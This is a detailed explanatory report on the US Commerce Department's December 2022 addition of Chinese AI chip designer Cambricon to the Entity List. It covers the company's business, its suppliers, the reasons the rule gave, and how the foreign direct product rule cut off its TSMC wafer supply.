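# Cambricon's December 2022 Addition to the US Entity List

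## Cambricon and its foreign suppliers before the listing

Cambricon Technologies is a Beijing company that designs chips for artificial intelligence. On 15 December 2022 the US Commerce Department announced it was adding Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, a list of organizations that may not receive goods covered by US export rules unless the government licenses the sale. Cambricon owned no factories and bought most of its wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are built, from TSMC in Taiwan. The listing also covered goods made outside the United States, so it threatened the manufacture of Cambricon's chips as well as its purchases from American firms.

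Cambricon came out of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi worked on a project, begun in 2008, to build processors specialised for neural networks. Its name refers to the Cambrian explosion, when many new animal forms appeared more than 500 million years ago. Chen Tianshi and the institute's asset-management company, Zhongke Suanyuan, set up the business on 15 March 2016 with registered capital of 900,000 yuan, according to *财务报表附注* (2025), the notes to its 2024 accounts. Chen Yunji soon went back to research, while Chen Tianshi, born in 1985, stayed to run the company. In September 2022 Chen Tianshi controlled 37.47% of the votes and Zhongke Suanyuan held 16.38% of the shares, according to *2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2022), the company's prospectus for a private sale of new shares.

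The institute also gave Cambricon a permanent, exclusive license to a set of its processor patents. Some went into Cambricon's first products, though the company described the patents as outside its core technology. At the end of 2019, institute employees working part-time at Cambricon made up about 4% of the company's research staff, according to its IPO prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020).

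### From phone processors to its own chips

Taking a chip from first design to first sample takes two to three years and several hundred million yuan, which the young company did not have. Cambricon therefore began by selling chip IP, ready-made circuit designs that other companies build into their own chips. Customers paid a fixed fee on delivery and then a royalty on each chip they sold.

Cambricon's main customer was HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. HiSilicon accounted for all of Cambricon's licensing income in 2017 and about 98% in 2018, and licensing brought in nearly all of Cambricon's revenue in both years. Then HiSilicon decided to develop its own AI processors. Cambricon's licensing income fell from 117 million yuan in 2018 to 69 million in 2019, and the company told investors that it could not quickly find another customer of that size. More than 100 million phones and other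 devices eventually contained the designs Cambricon licensed.

Cambricon had meanwhile started selling chips under its own brand, Siyuan (MLU in English). The first, the Siyuan 100, appeared in 2018, and the four that followed made up the range at the time of the listing. The dates below are from Cambricon's *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核问询函的回复* (2022), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange.

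| Chip | Released | Shipped in volume | Process | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 270 | 2019 | 2019 | 16 nm | Data centers, inference |
| Siyuan 220 | 2019 | 2021 | 16 nm | Edge devices |
| Siyuan 290 | 2020 | 2021 | 7 nm | Data centers, training |
| Siyuan 370 | 2021 | 2022 | 7 nm | Data centers, mainly inference |

Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and inference is running the finished model. Edge devices sit close to the source of their data, such as a gateway that processes sensor readings on the spot instead of sending them to a data center. A chip's process, given in nanometers, is its generation of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits more transistors into the same area and usually does more work for the same electricity. Moving from 16 to 7 nanometers therefore made Cambricon's chips more competitive but left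 fewer factories able to make them.

Cambricon went public during this change. Its shares began trading on 20 July 2020 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The company, which had never made an annual profit, sold 40.1 million new shares at 64.39 yuan each, raising about 2.6 billion yuan before costs. That price valued the company at about 25.8 billion yuan, or 58 times the previous year's revenue, according to the offering notice in China Securities Journal (2020).

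### Who bought the chips

Revenue rose from 444 million yuan in 2019 to 459 million in 2020 and 721 million in 2021. Most of it came from computing clusters, complete data-center installations that Cambricon assembled for city governments around its own cards. *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的审核中心意见落实函的回复* (2023), a later reply from Cambricon to the exchange, gives the breakdown for all three years, excluding a small amount of income from outside the main business.

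| Million yuan | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Jan–Sept 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | 296.2 | 325.7 | 455.6 | 11.9 |
| Cloud chips, cards and servers | 78.9 | 86.3 | 80.2 | 207.6 |
| Edge chips and cards | – | 20.8 | 175.2 | 35.0 |
| IP licensing and software | 68.8 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Other | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Total | 443.9 | 457.9 | 719.2 | 257.9 |

Clusters made up 63% of the 2021 total, and nearly all of that came from one project, in which an investment company backed by the local government in Kunshan, near Shanghai, bought 450 million yuan of equipment. The main buyer in 2020 was a city investment company in Nanjing. In 2019 it was Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai, where the Academy of Sciences had paid for the first phase of a computing center and the local authority paid for the second. A city that has built a cluster usually needs no more capacity for two or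 three years, so almost every year Cambricon had to find a new city or a past customer ready to expand.

Cambricon's cluster revenue for the first nine months of 2022 was tiny partly because of the timing of city government projects. Cities approve budgets in the first half of the year, hold tenders in the second and accept the finished work in the fourth quarter, when Cambricon books the revenue. On 18 November 2022, four weeks before the listing, it signed a 501 million yuan contract to extend the Nanjing center. However, the Kunshan buyer was 333 million yuan behind on its payments at the end of September, which Cambricon attributed to the pandemic and the timing of local budgets.

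The other lines also depended on a few buyers. One customer, which Cambricon called only "Company A", bought three quarters of the edge chips in 2021, then cut its orders because it had overstocked during the global chip shortage. In 2019 about 81% of cloud sales went to Sugon, a server maker in which Zhongke Suanyuan was also the main shareholder. By 2022 the cloud business had a broader customer base. In the first nine months of that year, Alibaba's cloud company was its second-largest customer, and cloud revenue was more than two and a half times the total for 2021.

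That growth started from a very small market share. Cambricon estimated that Nvidia held more than 90% of the Chinese market for cloud AI chips, then worth about 3.5 billion dollars a year, and that Cambricon, AMD and HiSilicon each had a single-digit share. It attributed the gap mostly to software, because Chinese internet companies had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to another chip takes time and money. Timing also hurt Cambricon. Nvidia announced the A100, a direct competitor of the Siyuan 290, in May 2020, before the Siyuan 290 was in volume production.

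Cambricon spent 1.14 billion yuan on research and development in 2021 to keep up with competitors. This was well over its revenue, and it lost 825 million yuan that year. It lost another 945 million in the first nine months of 2022. Because Cambricon was already losing money heavily before the United States listed it, its later losses cannot simply be attributed to the listing.

### From design to finished card

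Like many chip companies, including Nvidia, Cambricon is fabless, meaning it designs chips and pays others to make them. Its chips therefore pass through several companies before they can be installed in a server.

Chip design starts with architecture, where engineers decide which instructions the processor will understand and how its parts fit together. They then describe the circuit in a hardware description language, a programming language for electronics. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this description into a list of components and connections. Engineers use further tools to place the components on the chip, route the wires between them and simulate the result. This produces the layout, the drawing from which a factory works. Nobody can do this by hand for a chip with billions of transistors. Cambricon also licensed some circuit blocks, known as chip IP. Its main suppliers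 of design software and chip IP were the American companies Cadence and Synopsys and the British company ARM.

The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Cambricon mainly used TSMC. After the wafers are tested, a packaging company cuts them into individual chips, mounts each in a protective housing with electrical contacts and tests it again. Cambricon named the Taiwanese company ASE and the American company Amkor as its suppliers for this step. Some of its products combined several smaller pieces of silicon in one package, which makes packaging more demanding.

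Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the chip on a circuit board with memory and a heat sink to make an accelerator card, which slots into an ordinary server and takes over the AI calculations. Cambricon sold cards to server makers and internet companies. For clusters, it also bought servers, storage and network equipment and added its own management software, according to *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的第二轮审核问询函的回复* (2022), Cambricon's answers to the stock exchange's second round of questions.

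| Step | Main suppliers that Cambricon named | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and chip IP | Cadence, Synopsys, ARM | United States, United Kingdom |
| Wafers | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Packaging and testing | ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |

The list had hardly changed since the 2020 prospectus, which also named JCET, a mainland Chinese packaging company. Packaging was the only step for which Cambricon had named a major domestic supplier.

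The amount Cambricon paid each supplier is less clear. Its five largest direct suppliers received 92.64% of its spending on purchases in 2017, 82.53% in 2018 and 66.49% (363 million yuan) in 2019. TSMC's share can't be worked out from these percentages because Cambricon bought its wafers, design software and chip IP through agents, so a "direct supplier" could be a trading company. The decline is probably partly due to the cluster business, which took off in 2019 and required large purchases of servers and other equipment, so it is weak evidence that Cambricon had become less dependent on its foundry.

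In its 2022 prospectus, written before the listing, Cambricon warned that some suppliers' products were scarce or unavailable elsewhere, and that it could not replace those suppliers quickly at a reasonable cost. It added that worsening relations between China and the United States might affect the service it received from foundries and from suppliers of design software and chip IP. It said it would use both Chinese and foreign foundries for its less advanced chips.

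Cambricon's plans for its most advanced chips, however, depended on foreign foundries. It sought to raise up to 2.47 billion yuan in a share sale and spend about 810 million of it on chips using "advanced" processes. In the prospectus, Cambricon defined these as 5 nanometers or newer and noted that only leading foundries could manufacture them. In 2022 that meant, in practice, TSMC or Samsung.

Cambricon's inventories grew from 99 million yuan at the end of 2020 to 493 million in September 2022, partly because it bought ahead during the chip shortage. Some of this stock was older chips that it had failed to sell, so the figure overstates how long it could have kept supplying customers without new wafers.

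### What the Entity List does

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List and enforces export controls on commercial goods, including those that also have military uses. The interagency End-User Review Committee decides which organizations go on the list. Huawei, the best-known Chinese company on it, was added in May 2019.

An Entity List listing restricts the supply to a company of items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. The term covers goods, software and technology in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with a sufficient American contribution. A listing does not freeze the company's assets or stop Americans from buying its products.

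Anyone who wants to supply such an item to a listed company needs a license from BIS for that particular business. The supplier normally applies and has to state what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can agree, agree with conditions or refuse. Each entry on the list includes BIS's policy for reviewing applications. The strictest common policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is strong reason to approve. A supplier that goes ahead without a license risks heavy penalties and the loss of its right to export, so many stop deliveries as soon as a customer appears on the list.

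An ordinary Entity List entry would have affected Cambricon's access to design software first, since Cadence and Synopsys are American. It might have left the company's wafer supply largely unaffected, because a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to a Chinese design is not automatically subject to US rules.

On 7 October 2022, two months before the listing, BIS introduced license requirements for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. These requirements applied even to buyers that were not on any list. The same package created footnote 4, which Cambricon's Entity List entry would carry. The footnote extends an entry's license requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

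## What the December 2022 rule said and the reasons it gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new listings on 15 December 2022, and they took effect the next day. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published them on 19 December (volume 87, page 77505). The rule, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (BIS, 2022), added 36 organizations, 35 in China (including Hong Kong) and one in Japan. The table follows the breakdown in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (BIS, 2022).

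| Reason BIS gave | Number | Examples | Footnote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military modernization: major AI chip organizations | 21 | Cambricon, Institute of Computing Technology | Yes |
| Military modernization: direct ties to activities such as weapons development | 7 | AVIC Research Institute for Special Structures of Aeronautical Composites | No |
| Military modernization: others | 2 | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment | No |
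| Risk of passing goods to listed companies | 4 | Yangtze Memory Technologies | No |
| Surveillance of Uyghurs, and purchases for Iran's Revolutionary Guard | 1 | Tianjin Tiandi Weiye | No |
| Illegal exports to Iran for military drones | 1 | Beijing UniStrong | No |

Suppliers to all 36 entities needed a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. Footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to many goods made abroad, applied only to the 21 AI chip organizations. Goods already on their way aboard a ship or plane on 16 December could finish the journey under the old rules, but orders still in a warehouse needed a license.

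Ten of the 21 AI chip entries carry Cambricon's name, as Lin reported in *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC* for the Taiwanese news service DIGITIMES. In its 2024 accounts, Cambricon listed two of the other entries, Nanjing Aixi Information Technology as a wholly owned subsidiary and Guangdong Qinzhi Technology Research Institute as an associate, meaning a company it could influence but did not control. Guangdong Qinzhi's address is in Hengqin, the district that bought Cambricon's computing cluster in 2019. If both had the same status in 2022, Cambricon and its affiliates made up 12 of the 21 AI chip entries and a third of all entries in the rule.

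BIS had a practical reason to name so many companies, because in 2022 an Entity List entry did not automatically cover separately incorporated subsidiaries. Four of the 14 subsidiaries in Cambricon's 2024 accounts are missing from the rule, though some may not have existed when BIS wrote it.

Going by their names and addresses, seven of the other nine entries belong to China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defense electronics company, and most of these are connected to its 28th Research Institute in Nanjing. The remaining two are the Institute of Computing Technology, where Cambricon began, and the Key Laboratory of Information Systems Engineering. The laboratory's address is a building of the National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the Chinese armed forces.

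### The charge against Cambricon

BIS explained all 21 listings in one paragraph. It accused the organizations of obtaining or trying to obtain American items "in support of China's military modernization". It said that they were "major" organizations in the research, manufacture and sale of AI chips, and that they "are, or have close ties to," government organizations that support the Chinese military and defense industry. The paragraph contains no dates, products or buyers, and nothing specific to Cambricon.

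Cambricon indisputably acquired American items, including its design software, which is ordinary business for a chip designer. BIS published no evidence that it did so in support of the military, which is the part of the charge that matters.

The claim about close ties is so broad that it could be true of Cambricon even if the company had never dealt with the armed forces. The Institute of Computing Technology, a government organization and one of the 21 entities, owns shares in Cambricon. If the institute supports the military, as BIS asserted, that shareholding is arguably enough to make the claim true.

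The description also fits some of the entries badly. Cambricon manufactured no chips. By the end of 2024 it had invested only about 49,000 yuan in its Hong Kong subsidiary, a trading company, and 60,000 yuan in its Xiong'an subsidiary, so neither was a "major" chip organization on its own. BIS was evidently describing the group as a whole.

The Commerce Department gave more specific reasons for adding other organizations in the same rule. It said seven had direct ties to activities of concern, which involved hypersonic weapons, software for modeling weapons damage, and ballistic missile radomes, the covers that protect a missile's radar. It alleged that Beijing UniStrong had helped export one category of American electronics to Iran.

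BIS also changed the entry for CETC's 13th Research Institute, which had been on the list since 2018. The committee found that the institute had supplied Russian customers before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and was still contracting to do so. It declared the institute a Russian "military end user", a formal category that covers armed forces and organizations that support them and has its own license rules. BIS did not find that Cambricon was a military end user, so the rule does not prove that Cambricon is a military company.

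### How the committee decides

To list an organization, the End-User Review Committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the organization has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A general suspicion is not enough, but the committee does not have to meet a prosecutor's burden of proof or publish the facts, some of which may be classified. Readers therefore cannot tell from the thin paragraph on Cambricon how strong the evidence was.

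The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add an organization to the list, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Any one department can therefore keep Cambricon on the list, even if all the others want to remove it.

Cambricon had no formal opportunity to answer the charge before it was listed. A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then waits before the final version takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Entity List decisions from these steps. Acting quickly helps the government because a company with several months' warning could stockpile goods before the restrictions began.

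### Why YMTC's listing was different

Much of the attention at the time went to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of memory chips. BIS listed YMTC, its Japanese subsidiary and a firm called Hefei Core Storage Electronic because they might divert goods to companies already on the list. It named Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision as possible recipients, but did not accuse YMTC of supporting the military. BIS cited a similar risk of diversion for PXW Semiconductor, a start-up led by a former Huawei executive, but did not name the company that might receive its goods.

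The case against YMTC was therefore formally about what it might do in future. Alper (2022) reported in the Reuters article *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* that the US government was also investigating whether YMTC had already supplied Huawei without a license. YMTC also faced opposition in Congress, where Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, called it "an immediate threat to our national security".

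Cambricon still received the heavier penalty, because YMTC's entry had no footnote 4. BIS did not explain the difference, but it probably reflects how each company got its chips made. YMTC needed American equipment for its own chip factories, so an ordinary listing would hurt it badly. Cambricon relied on a foundry in Taiwan, and an ordinary listing might not have affected that supply.

### What the two governments said

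Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, presented the listings as a continuation of the October controls. He said they would make it much harder for China to use AI and other commercially available technologies to modernize its armed forces or violate human rights. His colleague Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing, gave a broader reason in a statement that Alper quoted. She said the United States had to "act decisively to deny access to advanced technologies" because the Chinese government was trying to remove the barriers between its military and civilian sectors.

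Kendler's argument applies to Cambricon regardless of what the company had sold, or to whom. If the Chinese military can draw on the work of any civilian company, a leading designer of AI chips is a concern simply because its chips are good. That may be why BIS wrote only one paragraph for organizations as different as a military university's laboratory and a company on the Shanghai stock exchange. But the argument would justify controls on the whole Chinese AI chip industry, while the legal standard calls for facts about the particular organization.

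The Chinese embassy in Washington called the listings "blatant economic coercion and bullying in the field of technology". In Xinhua's *China opposes US placing 36 Chinese entities on export controls 'entity list'* (2022), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said on 16 December that the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security" and was disrupting global supply chains. The spokesperson promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but did not discuss whether any of the listed companies had helped the military.

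The ministry did welcome BIS's decision, announced the same day, to remove 25 Chinese organizations from its Unverified List, which covers companies where BIS has been unable to check how American goods are used. The spokesperson said the removal showed that the two sides could settle specific concerns by talking. Of the 36 organizations in the new rule, only YMTC and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had been on the Unverified List, and BIS said it was listing those two for other reasons. So a failed inspection played no visible part in the case against Cambricon.

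### The public evidence on military ties

In public records, the evidence that Cambricon has close government ties is much stronger than the evidence that it helped the military. The Institute of Computing Technology held a large stake through Zhongke Suanyuan shortly before the listing, and Cambricon still reported the institute as a related party in its 2024 accounts. By then the two did little business together. Cambricon paid the institute about 580,000 yuan that year, for testing and for training postdoctoral researchers.

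The most suggestive evidence of a military connection is Cambricon's trade with the server maker Sugon. The United States put Sugon on the Entity List in June 2019, noting that the company had publicly acknowledged military users of its high-performance computers. That year Sugon was by far Cambricon's largest cloud customer, buying 64 million yuan of its products. Some of those chips could have reached the armed forces inside Sugon's servers, but Cambricon's sales figures cover only direct customers and don't show where the servers went. The trade also shrank quickly, and by 2020 Sugon was no longer among the five largest cloud customers, the smallest of which spent 3.4 million yuan.

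Most of the other large customers that Cambricon named to the Shanghai exchange in December 2022 look civilian. Besides the city projects in Hengqin, Nanjing and Kunshan, Cambricon sold an 81 million yuan cluster to a technology company in Xi'an and a 53 million yuan one to a data company in Wuxi. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and the server maker Inspur also bought its products. Its smaller cluster customers included a brain research center in Shanghai, a private college in Harbin and a supplier of power-grid equipment. These sales are some evidence that Cambricon was not mainly a military supplier, but weaker evidence that the military had no access to its chips, because a city computing center can serve many users.

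Cambricon also identified some of its largest customers only by a letter. Among the five largest customers in each product line, these unnamed companies brought in about 24% of its main revenue in 2021 and 47% in the first nine months of 2022. "Company G", a software and IT services business, was the largest buyer of cloud products in the 2022 period, ahead of Alibaba. Companies often hide customers' names for commercial reasons, so the letters are not a sign of military sales, but outsiders cannot rule such sales out.

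The Chinese military's purchasing offers another test of the charge. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examined 24 public contracts that military units and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. It found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers. Its examples of those designers included HiSilicon and Sugon but not Cambricon.

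This result is evidence against any large direct trade between Cambricon and the military in 2020, but the sample was small and covered only contracts that the military chose to publish. It also predates volume shipments of Cambricon's most capable chips, which began in 2021. And CSET found that the military often bought finished AI systems from private companies and universities, and those contracts might not name the chip designer.

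Larger studies have since confirmed the military's interest in American chips. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, drawing on thousands of military procurement documents from the previous three years, reported that the armed forces were acquiring advanced American chips and AI models trained on them. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which named a specific accelerator model.

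Nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. The rest were for other models, some of which could be Chinese. The strong preference for Nvidia makes it less likely that Cambricon was an important military supplier before the listing, but it does not prove that the armed forces never used Cambricon's chips.

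## How the rule cut Cambricon off from TSMC

An ordinary Entity List entry would probably not have stopped TSMC from supplying Cambricon. US export rules normally cover a foreign product bound for China only if controlled American parts and materials make up more than 25% of its value. The American machines TSMC uses to process a wafer don't count toward that share, and the wafer itself contains almost nothing American. Footnote 4 instead applies the rules based on how the factory made the product.

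BIS had already written a similar rule for Huawei in 2020, known as footnote 1, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September that year, according to TSMC's *2022 Annual Report*. Footnote 4 followed in the package of controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued on 7 October 2022. BIS explained that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts based on American technology, so conventional controls would not stop those parts. The rule first applied to 28 Chinese organizations that were already on the list, including the server maker Sugon and the National University of Defense Technology, and BIS added Cambricon to the group ten weeks later.

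### How footnote 4 works

The rule, section 734.9(e)(2) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), has a product test and a customer test. A foreign-made item that meets both is "subject to the EAR", as if it came from the United States.

An item can meet the product test in two ways:

- It is the "direct product" of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls in one of 18 categories. These include software and technology for developing and producing electronics.
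- It comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of American technology or software in those categories. A single "major component" of the plant, meaning a machine essential to production, is enough.

The machine can come from outside the United States if its maker used the relevant American technology. Every leading chip factory relies on such equipment, so practically any advanced chip in the world meets the product test.

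An item meets the customer test if the supplier has "knowledge" that a footnote 4 organization is a party to the deal, for example as buyer, recipient or end user. It also meets the test if the supplier knows that the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, a part or piece of equipment that such an organization produces, buys or orders. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions.

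Once an item meets both tests, nobody may send it to the listed organization without a license. The requirement covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one country. Footnote 4 is slightly stricter than the Huawei rule. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, its product test has two extra categories, which cover encryption software and technology. The Huawei rule also lets suppliers use license exceptions, which are standing permissions for certain kinds of trade, while the footnote 4 text mentions only a license.

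### An order for Siyuan 290 wafers

Suppose Cambricon had ordered more wafers for its Siyuan 290 in January 2023. TSMC made this chip on its 7-nanometer process, according to TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. The wafers would meet the product test because TSMC's production lines include essential equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and they would meet the customer test because Cambricon would be the buyer. TSMC would then need a license to ship them, and BIS would presumptively refuse it.

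Cambricon usually bought wafers through agents, but this would not have exempted its orders from the rule. TSMC would know whose design it was making, and the rule covers wafers that go into a listed company's products whoever places the order. It would also cover an order from a Cambricon subsidiary that was not on the list, if the chips were for the parent company's cards. TSMC could not have avoided the rule by using its factory in Nanjing, because a delivery inside China is also a transfer that needs a license.

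The December rule also affected orders that TSMC had already accepted, because it exempted only goods in transit and a 7-nanometer wafer takes roughly three months to make. Cambricon could not receive wafers still in the factory unless BIS granted a license. It could still sell the chips in its own warehouse, since footnote 4 restricts supplies to a listed company.

### Why the October controls had not stopped TSMC

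The October package also contained a foreign direct product rule for powerful chips, whoever in China was buying them. It covered chips that met two thresholds. One was for the exchange of data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic with ordinary working memory. The other was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated as follows:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

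The bits measure the length of the numbers the chip works with. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest score counts. BIS relies on the best speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so published specifications are the right figures to use. The speeds below come from slides by ZOMI, who teaches an online course on AI systems.

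| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Score | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | Yes |
| Siyuan 290 | 512 trillion | 4,096 | No |
| Siyuan 370 (X8 card) | 256 trillion | 2,048 | No |

*浪潮联合寒武纪发布AI服务器“扬子江”* (2021), an announcement by the server maker Inspur carried by Huanqiu, also supports the Siyuan 290 figure. It advertises a machine with eight of the chips at 4,096 trillion 8-bit operations, or 512 trillion per chip. A figure of 1,024 trillion also circulates. *Cambricon's first AI training chip starts mass production with TSMC's 7nm process* (Kang, 2021) gives that figure along with a 4-bit speed for a machine with four of the chips. The two numbers match only if the 1,024 trillion are 4-bit operations, which multiplied by four give the same score of 4,096. Multiplying by eight instead would wrongly put the chip far over the limit.

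The Siyuan 290 met the October rule's data threshold, with 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips, but its processing score was about 15% too low for the rule to cover it. BIS seems to have set the processing threshold just below the A100's score, which happened to leave Cambricon's best chip outside the rule.

Footnote 4 has no performance threshold, so it blocked both the Siyuan 290 and the Siyuan 220, a small chip for edge devices that was far below the October limits.

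A competitive data-center chip from Cambricon's planned 5-nanometer generation would probably have scored above 4,800, so TSMC would have needed a license to make it even if BIS had never listed Cambricon. The October rule also required a Chinese company to get a US license before sending a foreign foundry the production design for such a chip, if the company had used American software to create the design. Cambricon could have avoided these requirements by keeping a new chip's score or data links below the limits, as Nvidia did with the versions of its chips it made for China. The listing removed that option and also cut off the supply of the chips Cambricon was already selling.

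### When TSMC's deliveries ended

TSMC could not legally supply Cambricon after 16 December 2022 without a license, and there is no public sign that it received one. The date of its last delivery is much less certain.

Cambricon gave no date in its first response. The South China Morning Post reported that an executive told investors the company was still reading the documents and assessing the possible impact. In a February 2023 reply to the Shanghai exchange, Cambricon still named TSMC as its main source of wafers and said its relations with its main suppliers were stable. Some of this wording was probably left over from earlier filings. But Cambricon added a warning that "switching to new suppliers" would cost money and could hurt its results in the long run. It didn't name the suppliers it expected to lose.

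TSMC was no more specific. *TSMC CEO warns of weakening trust among countries* (Wu, 2022), published two days after BIS announced the listing, reports that chief executive C.C. Wei warned of the dangers of excessive export controls. In the discussion of export controls in its annual report, TSMC gave the date it cut off Huawei but did not mention Cambricon, and said that the controls had not materially affected its results. This is weak evidence of whether TSMC stopped supplying Cambricon. Cambricon's entire revenue in 2021 was a little over 100 million dollars, while TSMC's sales in 2022 exceeded 70 billion, so TSMC could have lost all of Cambricon's business without any visible effect. TSMC may also have kept quiet because of a 2021 Chinese law that, it told investors, lets Chinese companies sue multinationals for losses caused by obeying foreign rules.

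TSMC's treatment of another customer suggests that it quickly stopped supplying Cambricon. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that TSMC suspended shipments to Biren, another Chinese designer of AI chips, in October 2022 while TSMC's lawyers were still working out whether the new rules applied. Tom's Hardware summarized the report in *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to China's GPU Specialist, Biren*. BIS had not listed Biren at that point. Cambricon's listing clearly restricted shipments to it, so TSMC is unlikely to have continued them.

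Cambricon's later products also point to a break with TSMC. ZOMI's slides list TSMC's 7-nanometer process for the Siyuan 590, the next chip after the 370, but they mark its performance as still awaited, so the process may have been an expectation too. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reported that the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690, depend on SMIC, China's largest foundry. Most likely, TSMC stopped supplying Cambricon in mid-December 2022 and Cambricon then moved its new designs to SMIC, but neither company has confirmed the date.

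To move a chip to another foundry, engineers have to lay it out again, check the new layout and have new masks made, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto the wafer. This is necessary even if both foundries call their process 7 nanometers, because each process has its own design kit, software that specifies what the foundry's machines can make.

### Design software, packaging and memory

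Cambricon's other foreign suppliers faced the same license requirement, though for Cadence and Synopsys it did not depend on footnote 4. The requirement covered their new design software, updates and much of their technical support, since updates and such support count as exports of software or technology. The listing did not disable the copies Cambricon already had, which may be why the company could say in February 2023 that the effect on its research was limited so far. But engineers need new versions of the software and new design kits for each generation of manufacturing.

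ARM is British, but it does some of its engineering in the United States. Any of its circuit designs that contain enough controlled American technology, or are a direct product of that technology, would need a license. The share of ARM's catalog that this covers is not public.

Packaging created a more immediate problem. ASE and Amkor, which packaged Cambricon's chips, have most of their factories in Asia. A chip finished in one of those factories is a foreign-made item, so shipping it to a listed company requires a license if the factory has essential equipment derived from American technology. Wafers that TSMC had delivered to a packaging company abroad before 16 December could therefore have been stranded there, though it is unknown whether any were. Packaging was easier to replace than wafers because Cambricon had used the mainland Chinese company JCET before.

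The rule's effect on Cambricon's memory supply depended on the chip. The Siyuan 290 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data very quickly. In 2022, only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made this memory in quantity, and footnote 4 applies to Korean factories as it does to Taiwanese ones. The Siyuan 370 uses LPDDR5, a slower type common in phones, so Cambricon had a better chance of finding a Chinese supplier for it.

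### Does the rule cover wafers from SMIC?

As written, the rule also covers wafers that SMIC makes for Cambricon with American equipment. SMIC's factories in China contain such equipment, and the product test makes no exception for a plant in the customer's own country. The license requirement expressly includes a "transfer (in-country)", so it applies even though a sale from SMIC to Cambricon never crosses a border. If SMIC makes Cambricon's wafers with that equipment and has no license, it is apparently breaking US law. BIS took a similar view of Huawei's Ascend AI processors in May 2025, when it warned companies that using them anywhere could violate US export controls.

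The rule is easier to enforce against TSMC than against SMIC. TSMC sells mostly to American customers and needs a constant supply of American equipment, so it has strong reasons to obey. SMIC has less to lose, because the United States put it on the Entity List in 2020 and already restricts what it can buy. US officials cannot freely inspect a factory in Shanghai or seize wafers there, and the Chinese government wants domestic foundries to serve companies like Cambricon.

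The Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, 500,000 dollars for 74 unlicensed shipments, worth 17.1 million dollars, to a packaging company connected with SMIC, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SMIC*. GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error. Huawei, meanwhile, launched a phone in 2023 with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC made, although both companies were on the list and, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted, the controls explicitly aimed to prevent this.

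The United States has instead tried to limit what SMIC can make. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a license to send items subject to the EAR for chip production at any factory in China that makes processors at 14 or 16 nanometers or below. Cambricon can use SMIC, but these controls limit SMIC's capacity, and Huawei also wants to use it.

### What TSMC could make if Cambricon left the list

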